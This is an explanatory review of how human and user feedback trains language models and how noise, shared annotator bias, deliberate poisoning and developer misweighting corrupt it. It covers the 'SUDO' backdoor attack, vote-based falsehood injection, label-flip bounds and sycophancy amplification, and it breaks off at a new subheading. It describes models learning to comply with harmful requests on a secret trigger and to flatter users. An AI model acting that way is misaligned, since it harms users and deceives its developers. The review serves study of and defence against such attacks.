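# Poisoned and biased feedback data as a cause of failures in deployed language models

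## How human feedback trains a language model, and how it can be corrupted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline harmful requests. Developers correct this in a second stage, called post-training. Much of this stage relies on preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator chose as better. The annotator is usually a paid worker, sometimes a user of the finished product, and increasingly another language model.

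The best-known way of training on these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant technique for aligning a pre-trained model with human goals. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or a written rubric can grade is now also a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). But no software test can decide whether a story is engaging, so developers still depend on somebody's judgement for qualities like that. If the judgements are wrong or have been tampered with, or if the developer uses them badly, the released model can have faults.

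### From one comparison to a released model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old but unusually well documented. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the pre-trained model GPT-3 and first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote the examples for about 13,000 prompts. The next step was to collect comparisons between the model's own answers. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The SFT model writes several such stories, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A contractor ranks between four and nine of them, and software splits the ranking into pairs, so nine stories yield 36 comparisons. In one pair, the contractor might have ranked story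 A above story B.

Story A doesn't have to be good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can still learn from the choice.

OpenAI next used all the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these scores and people's choices is a statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

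$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores of the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

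In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty from each score. This penalty is weighted by a coefficient $\beta$ and grows as the model drifts away from its SFT version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. The contractor who preferred story A is no longer involved, but that choice slightly adjusted the reward model, which now scores answers that no person has read. An error in the judgements can therefore spread well beyond the prompts on which it arose.

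A shorter route exists. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same penalised objective. For any reward $r$, the language model $\pi$ that best satisfies that objective obeys

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

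where $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimise directly on the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, a_i) - s_\theta(x_i, b_i)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

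Here $N$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ is the answer the annotator preferred, and $b_i$ is the rejected answer. The weights of the model being trained are $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score and is positive when the model being trained gives an answer more probability than the reference model does. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

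The gradient of this loss is large for a pair that the model orders differently from the annotator, and small for a pair that it orders the same way. When the labels are correct, training therefore concentrates on the model's mistakes. But a false label on a pair that the model had ordered correctly also produces a large gradient, which pushes the model toward the wrong order.

Nvidia's recent open Nemotron models are still trained with a reward model that learns from people's choices. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reward model that is itself a large language model, trained on human judgements from a public dataset named HelpSteer3, part of the votes that visitors cast on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and some newer comparisons. Nvidia switched to generative reward models like this one because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they cope better with unfamiliar answers than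 the traditional kind and so leave less room for reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score highly without answering better. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the reward model compares every answer with a fixed one from another company's model.

### Who gives the feedback

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed those who judged general, scientific and coding answers, and the company Translated managed the multilingual work. Three to five people judged each pair of answers independently, gave written reasons, and were told not to use language models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language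 Models* (2026) notes, however, that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation.

Users are the second source of feedback. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users press thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar provision and says the company stores the conversation for up to five years. Neither page gives the share of training data that comes from votes.

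Little is known about who uses the feedback buttons, either. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% said they had used the thumbs buttons, 62.9% said they had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29.0% said they had written comments. Daily users were somewhat more likely to vote. These figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because the researchers recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other candidates with a question about giving feedback. They acknowledge that the sample does not represent any wider group. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, found that only about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations received a thumbs vote. It seems that many people vote at some point but very few answers receive a vote, and when votes are that rare, a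 few persistent users can supply a substantial share of them.

Developers can also try to infer approval or annoyance from what users type next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' replies helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

The third source of feedback is other models. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023, use judgements from GPT-4 instead of people. This avoids careless workers, but Wang and colleagues object that it makes the quality of the data depend on GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.0% on one benchmark of such judgements. They add that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges its own output against written principles. Lambert writes that it is unknown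 how developers of the latest models balance human and AI judgements.

Outsiders can inspect very little of this. Lambert's chapter states that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert softens this to "very few" and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. The two statements differ less than they seem to, because HelpSteer3 is only part of what went into the judge for *Nemotron 3 Super*, although it is public, with 40,476 comparisons, its annotator guidelines and its filtering rules. Nvidia has also gone further than most by announcing, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the release of the reward model itself, which lets outsiders test what it scores highly. Other developers may be restricted by contract, since according to Lambert the default terms of data vendors often prohibit the buyer from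 publishing. An outsider investigating a faulty model can therefore usually examine the model but not the judgements used to train it.

### Four kinds of fault

The contractor comparing the bear stories may be tired and click on the wrong one. This is label noise, random error with no consistent direction, and some of it is always present. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found 72% agreement among its workers, where chance would have produced 50%. Taking the majority of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Not all disagreement is error, though, since two careful readers may like different stories. Criteria can also be unsettled. The researchers on that project agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of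 the cases they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unsettled criteria.

Annotator bias shifts judgments in a consistent direction. Annotators who are short of time may keep choosing the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough, and the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher. A majority vote does not help if the voters share the habit. Lambert lists several suspected biases, including length, formatting, the opening words of an answer, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Such suspicions need to be checked against the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found no general preference for agreement. It found a leaning only for particular combinations of claims, users and instructions.

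Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of feedback data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) designed and simulated an attack in which a malicious annotator writes harmful requests, ends each with the secret word "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator's aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model refuses such requests in ordinary use but complies when the word is present.

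In the fourth kind of fault, the developer misuses sound judgements. For example, a user may press thumbs down because a correct answer arrived slowly. If the developer's software counts that vote against the text, the model learns to avoid a good answer. A developer may also give useful votes too much weight, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs votes as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considered the votes informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also noted that users' votes can favour agreeable answers, so this case involves some bias as well and does not fit neatly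 into one kind of fault.

The finished model may look the same in all four cases. A model that endorses a false medical claim whenever a user states it with confidence may have learned to do so because chance errors dominated the few comparisons on that subject, because annotators liked being agreed with, because somebody planted votes for the claim, or because the developer let user satisfaction outweigh accuracy. The reward model and the DPO loss both receive a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. Routine tests may miss the problem too. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary test data, and the damage showed only on prompts containing the trigger. The four causes need different remedies, however. Collecting more votes per comparison reduces noise but not a bias that annotators share, and deleting suspicious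 records doesn't correct a developer's decision to give user satisfaction too much weight.

### Who can tamper, and with what

Papers on poisoning generally assume that an attacker already has access. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of image generators, that they assume access to the annotation workforce and could not verify it. The same caution applies to language models. Published procedures do show how much each participant would control.

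An annotator chooses the better answer and, under some procedures, also writes the prompt. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr altered for their simulation, the same person did both, which makes the "SUDO" attack possible, though the answers still came from the model. HelpSteer3 gives an annotator far less control, partly because its prompts came from existing collections of conversations. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, then averaged them, or discarded the pair if even those three lay far apart. Under these rules, a lone saboteur could get a pair discarded or turned into a tie, but it would take several annotators acting together to reverse the result when the others agreed on the winner.

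The contractor is the company that recruits and trains the annotators and delivers the finished batches. It could therefore influence every judgement in a delivery, or change records after the annotators have finished. Differences within the HelpSteer3 data suggest that a contractor may also influence judgements unintentionally. Annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one answer as clearly better, whereas those from Translated tended to rate the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, although easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference.

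A dataset publisher has the widest control, choosing the prompts, both answers, the labels and what to leave out. Developers do rely on publishers, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting new judgements. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), for example, collects French speakers' votes on pairs of answers and offers them for RLHF and DPO. An intruder with access to a stored dataset might have less control. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip existing labels.

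An ordinary user controls the prompt and the vote, while the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a user can still use votes to train a model to state a falsehood. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that an invented animal called a wag exists or that it does not. Whenever the model states that wags exist, the attacker upvotes the answer. The odds are deliberately near even, because an answer that never appears cannot be upvoted, and upvoting one that the model always gives would change the model little. The researchers tested this on small open models in a simulated training pipeline. After training, the models also asserted in quite different contexts that wags exist.

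How much one user can achieve this way depends on how the developer handles the votes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, which would also limit a lone attacker unless they had many accounts. Anthropic separates thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy but may make it harder to notice that many votes came from the same person.

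## What theory predicts about random errors, shared biases and deliberate flips

Reward modelling and DPO use explicit formulas to turn judgements into scores, so we can calculate what a given kind of error should do to the trained model, at least in a simplified setting. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and there are only two possible answers, an honest one that corrects the user and an agreeable one that doesn't. Suppose also that annotators prefer the honest answer 60% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the annotators are people or models.

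### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose that careless clicks reverse a quarter of the judgements at random. The honest answer then wins 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% of the comparisons. Its lead has halved, but it is still ahead. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, gives the general rule for DPO. If random errors reverse labels at a rate $\eta$, the model learns a true preference probability $P$ as

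$$P_{\text{noisy}} = P + (1-2P)\,\eta$$

If each preference label is flipped at random with probability $\eta$, the probability that the labels favor a given answer moves closer to one half, and its distance from one half is multiplied by $1-2\eta$. The two answers keep their order as long as $\eta$ is below one half.

How serious this problem is depends on what one measures. *ROPO* describes DPO as "not noise-tolerant" because noise shifts the learned probability. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measure only how often the trained model orders a new pair correctly, and their result is more reassuring. If the model's internal representation separates the two kinds of prompt well and there is enough data, their bound on the error rate stays near zero for noise rates up to just below one half. With poorly separated prompts, the model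 needs many more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on deliberately flipped labels, and accuracy did decay at different speeds on different datasets. They also cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, are noise, so tolerance to high noise rates matters in practice.

None of this protects against a shared bias. Suppose instead that a quarter of the annotators always pick the agreeable answer, while the rest judge as before. The honest answer now wins only 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of the comparisons, so the preference reverses. This happens because all the biased annotators' changes favour the agreeable answer. They change fewer judgements than the careless clicks did (15% instead of 25%), since they would have picked the agreeable answer 40% of the time anyway.

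In this example, the reversal happens once more than one annotator in six is biased. If careful annotators preferred the honest answer 90% of the time, more than 44% of annotators would have to be biased to cause a reversal. Shared biases are therefore most dangerous on questions where careful annotators are almost evenly divided.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the same calculation in a general form. If a fraction $f$ of judgements comes from annotators under a common influence that moves the probability of a choice by $\delta$, the average probability moves by $f\delta$. Here that is 0.25 × (−0.60) = −0.15. They consider psychological strain from distressing work, which they suspect makes people favour emotionally validating answers, though they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The arithmetic holds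 for any shared tendency.

Collecting more data makes the right result more likely when errors are random, but less likely when annotators share a bias. If random errors leave annotators choosing the honest answer 55% of the time, the agreeable answer would win a majority of five comparisons 41% of the time, but a majority of a thousand less than 0.1% of the time. With the biased annotators, who choose the honest answer 45% of the time, the agreeable answer would almost certainly win a majority of a thousand. Similarly, if three annotators drawn at random vote on each pair, the honest answer's share rises from 55% to 57.5% with random errors but falls from 45% to 42.5% with the biased annotators.

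A correction designed for random errors can make a bias worse. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the learner knows the rate of random flips, though in practice the researchers tune it by cross-validation. A developer who knew the rate was 25% could invert the formula above and recover the true 60% from the observed 55%. Applying the same inversion to the biased 45% gives 40%, which is even further from the true 60%.

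Annotators who share an employer, a schedule or a set of instructions may also make correlated errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that correlation doesn't change the average shift $f\delta$ but reduces the amount of independent information. In their example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. With so few effective votes, a true 55% majority would appear reversed about one time in four, so errors that would cancel across the whole industry may not cancel within one delivery of data. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

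### From a small lead to a large change in behaviour

Training can magnify even the slight preference implied by a 45% win rate. A model that fits the judgements exactly learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds in the data, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives for DPO. For unbiased annotators, the gap is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41 in favour of the honest answer. For the biased group, it is log(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20.

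The penalised objective then determines what the language model does with the gap. Solving the equation that links reward and policy for the optimal model $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe as an exponential tilt. The odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(gap/β), so a small β turns a modest gap into a large change.

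Suppose the model gives the agreeable answer 20% of the time before training and β is 0.1. Training on unbiased judgements multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 58, so the agreeable answer nearly disappears. Training on the biased judgements instead multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.4, making it the more common answer.

| Judgements | Honest answer wins | Score gap (honest minus agreeable) | Agreeable answers after training, β = 0.1 | Agreeable answers after training, β = 0.5 |
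|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60% | +0.41 | 0.4% | 10% |
| A quarter reversed at random | 55% | +0.20 | 3.3% | 14% |
| A quarter of annotators always agreeable | 45% | −0.20 | 65% | 27% |

Random errors leave some agreeable answers that clean data would have removed, but training still improves the model. With the shared bias, training makes the model worse. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but the model also learns less from good judgements.

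Even a slight bias can have a visible effect. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the judgements shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an evenly split preference from 50% to 53%. The resulting score gap is only 0.12, but with β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by 3.3.

The calculation assumes one prompt with two possible answers, so nothing learned from other examples affects the result. It also assumes that the annotators' preferences are known exactly, as if from unlimited data, and that the score gap matches them. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective and that the reference model can produce both answers. The 25% share of biased annotators is invented for the example.

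Real answers also differ in many respects at once. Bhalla and colleagues show that if the rewarded properties are statistically independent, the reward is a sum of terms, one for each property. Some terms may correspond to properties that the developer never meant to reward but that happened to accompany the preferred answers. The tilt makes those properties more likely too. An agreeable tone could therefore become more common even if no annotator consciously chose it, as long as preferred answers had it more often than rejected ones.

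### How training amplifies a liking for agreement

The most detailed theory of this process for sycophancy comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts that convey a false belief and divide all possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of endorsing answers before training. With β written as the strength of the penalty (their own β is its inverse), the change in that share is

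$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over the endorsing and correcting answers that the untrained model would give. In the example above the formula gives a rise of 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the model almost never endorses the belief before training. A model that very probably gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes, therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify. The factor is largest at even odds ($p = 1/2$), like those in the coin-flip attack from *LLM Hypnosis*.

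When the penalty is strong, training makes endorsing answers more common if their average reward is higher than that of corrections, and less common if it is lower. When the penalty is weak, rare high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose that every correction scores 0.1, while 99% of endorsing answers score 0 and 1% score 1, so endorsing answers score lower on average. With β = 1, their share falls slightly, from 20% to about 19%. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 95%, because the model learns to produce the rare kind that scores 1. A developer who checked only average rewards would wrongly expect the share to fall in both cases.

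Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the annotators. If their preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model reproduces them, endorsing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when annotators' average log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer is positive. This average can be negative even if annotators usually favour agreement. For instance, if endorsing answers win 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but lose 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative because the tenth pair's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined.

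This kind of bias favours whatever the user believes rather than one side of a dispute, so balancing a dataset between, say, left-wing and right-wing users would not remove it. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception may prefer answers that share it. If they are right, thumbs votes should be especially prone to this bias, since the voter is usually the person who asked the question.

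The researchers did test the link between rewards and behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

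This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the researchers did not examine the comparisons used to train these reward models and so could not show that biased judgements, by people or by models, had produced the gap. On most of the prompts, the reward also favoured correcting the user.

The researchers propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of endorsing answers, just large enough to stop training from increasing their share. In the two-answer example the amount is 0.20, which keeps the agreeable answer at 20%, much better than 65% but well above the 0.4% that unbiased judgements would have produced. The remedy requires software that reliably recognises agreement, and the researchers warn that a model trained against such software may learn to exploit its errors.

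### What one flipped label does

An attacker who flips labels deliberately can choose which ones to flip. To see what a single flip does in DPO, write $u$ for the score gap $s_\theta(x,a) - s_\theta(x,b)$ between the preferred answer $a$ and the rejected answer $b$. With the correct label, the comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(u)$ to the loss, and with the flipped label it contributes $-\log\sigma(-u)$. The gradients with respect to the model's weights are

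$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\nabla u, \qquad \nabla\big[-\log\sigma(-u)\big] = \sigma(u)\,\nabla u$$

Subtracting the gradient for the correct label from the gradient for the flipped one leaves

$$\Delta g = \nabla u = \beta\,\nabla\big(\log\pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model drops out because its weights are frozen. If the loss is an average over $N$ comparisons, the shift in the total gradient is this vector divided by $N$.

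Flipping a label changes the weight by the same total amount however confident the model is, because the terms that depend on confidence cancel. If the model already orders the pair correctly with a gap of 3, the correct label has a weight of 0.05 and the flipped label has a weight of 0.95 in the opposite direction, so the total change is 1. If the gap is zero, both weights are 0.5, and the total change is still 1.

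The result is even simpler for log-linear policies, a class of models that theorists often use because the mathematics is manageable. Such a model describes each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$, called features, and makes the probability of the answer proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$. Training changes only the weights $\theta$. The shift then becomes

$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big(\psi(x,a) - \psi(x,b)\big)$$

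which does not depend on $\theta$ at all. Anyone who knows the features can work out the effect of each flip on the gradient before training begins, and the effects of several flips simply add up.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, bases its theory on this property. ("Offline" means that the developer trains on a dataset collected beforehand.) The attacker wants training to produce a particular target model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean data at that model's weights. Training will settle there only if the flips cancel $g$. When no feature list is longer than 1, each flip changes the gradient by a vector of length at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips, where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of $g$. This minimum grows with how strongly the clean data pushes training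 away from the target.

The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. They hold when the effects of individual flips are small and point in many different directions, so that even the best-chosen flips have too little combined effect. An attack may still be impossible when these conditions are not met, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

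In one experiment on real data, the researchers took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, chose seven labels to flip and defined the target by the result. Their methods recovered the seven flips, and retraining moved the model towards the target. Because the target was built from those flips, it was already known to be reachable, so the experiment does not show how easily somebody could reach a target of their own choosing. As a defence, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate in advance which flips would matter most and trim those pairs.

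### How much data an attacker would have to add

Some attackers cannot alter existing labels but can contribute new comparisons. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many they would need. Their attacker is very powerful: it knows the clean dataset and the training method, and can construct a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. For RLHF with a penalty and single exchanges, a sufficient number of added comparisons is

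$$n_{\text{added}} \le \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons in the clean dataset, $\omega^\dagger$ contains the weights of a reward model that would produce the target behaviour, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a separate penalty on large reward weights. If $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert = 1$, the bound is about 72,000, roughly seven times the number of clean comparisons.

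The formula gives an upper bound on the number of comparisons an attacker needs to add, so it doesn't guarantee any protection. Fewer may be enough, and none are needed if the clean data already favours the target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes the result as showing that the attacker needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

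A guarantee of safety would need a lower bound, and Nika and colleagues provide one for DPO:

$$n_{\text{added}} \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2 \times 0.278}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 \right\rceil - n$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the target and reference models, and $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance for missing the target. The bound subtracts the size of the clean dataset. With $\lambda$ = 1, a distance of 10 between the two models and a negligible tolerance, it comes to 360 − 10,000, a negative number that rules out nothing. Moreover, $\lambda$ here is the strength of an additional penalty on departures from the reference weights. The ordinary DPO loss has no such penalty, and without it the bound is never informative.

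The researchers also find that DPO tends to resist an attack better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is meaningful only for distant targets or small clean datasets and is not a reason to expect DPO to be safer in general.

### Where the assumptions fail for large models

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer to each prompt separately. This isn't possible in a language model, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and answers, and changing a weight for one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this mismatch can make DPO reverse a preference even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

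Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable weight, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, the model can fit them best by raising the weight, because A is better than C. This also makes B, the best answer, less likely, and the average reward falls. The fall comes from the choice of which answers to compare, since all the labels are correct.

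A one-weight model is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often this happens in models with billions of weights. But it does mean an investigator cannot infer from a reversed preference alone that the labels were biased or poisoned. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly finds that DPO and RLHF may produce very different models, depending on how the preferred and rejected answers are distributed.

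The results on flipped labels are also weaker for large models. The expression for $\Delta g$ is exact for any differentiable model, but in a neural network this vector changes with the weights. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* acknowledges that flips that cancel the gradient at the target then guarantee very little. Training might settle somewhere else, since a neural network's loss can have many low points.

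With a separate reward model, a flip shifts the reward model's gradient in much the same way, but the language model's final behaviour also depends on the penalty and the reinforcement learning algorithm. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation at this stage, but real reward models have errors of their own. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments in which a model's score kept rising after its quality, as judged by a larger reward model, had begun to fall. Two developers could therefore train on the same faulty judgements and release models that show the fault to quite different degrees.

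## Experiments that deliberately poison feedback

The theory predicts which way bad judgements push a model, but not how far a real model will move. To measure this, researchers corrupt a known part of a preference dataset, then compare a model trained on the corrupted version with one trained on the clean version. If nothing else differs, any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the corrupted records. Few other kinds of evidence link a fault so firmly to feedback. But the researchers choose the poisoning rate and what the attacker controls, so their results don't show how likely such an attack is.

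### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the chatbot

Much of the later work builds on Rando and Tramèr's simulation of a malicious annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever the prompt contains a secret word. They altered the harmlessness part of Anthropic's human comparisons, about 42,500 pairs, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights (7B and 13B). They first tested the reward models by counting how often each scored the original annotators' preferred answer higher.

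| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | Accuracy with the cue, 7B | Accuracy with the cue, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 210 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Just over 200 poisoned pairs cut the average accuracy from about 75% to 44%. A reward model with no overall preference would score 50%, so one that scores 44% slightly favors the harmful answer. These models order only about three-quarters of ordinary pairs correctly, so completely reversing their preferences would leave accuracy at roughly 25%. A poisoning rate of 5% brings accuracy close to that level, and doubling the rate has almost no further effect. Without the cue, the poisoned reward models' accuracy stayed between 74% and 77%.

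The chatbots trained with these reward models were much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr added the secret word to 224 test prompts and had a clean reward model score the replies. In both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared only when the poisoning rate reached 5%, and it grew stronger at 10%.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model trains on harmful answers the attacker has marked as better, but in the next stage it can only reinforce answers the chatbot writes itself. A chatbot that nearly always refuses seldom writes harmful answers, so even a badly corrupted reward model has few to reinforce. (The factor $p(1-p)$ in Shapira and colleagues' formula expresses the same limit.) A higher poisoning rate helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed scores. It also puts the cue into more of the prompts, which gives the chatbot more chances to write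 a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that RLHF already has to cope with a lot of disagreement between annotators. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

The 5% threshold isn't fixed. The attack also worked at 3% when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage over the prompts twice, or when they confined the poison to a single harmful topic, although the single-topic backdoor hardly spread to other topics. The researchers also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't look for false labels. The attack would presumably be harder if either assumption were false.

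RLHF did have one advantage for the attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, because a successful attack on the full process produced a backdoor that carried over to unfamiliar prompts and topics. When they trained models on the same poisoned data with SFT alone, the backdoor did not carry over.

### Attackers who also write the answers

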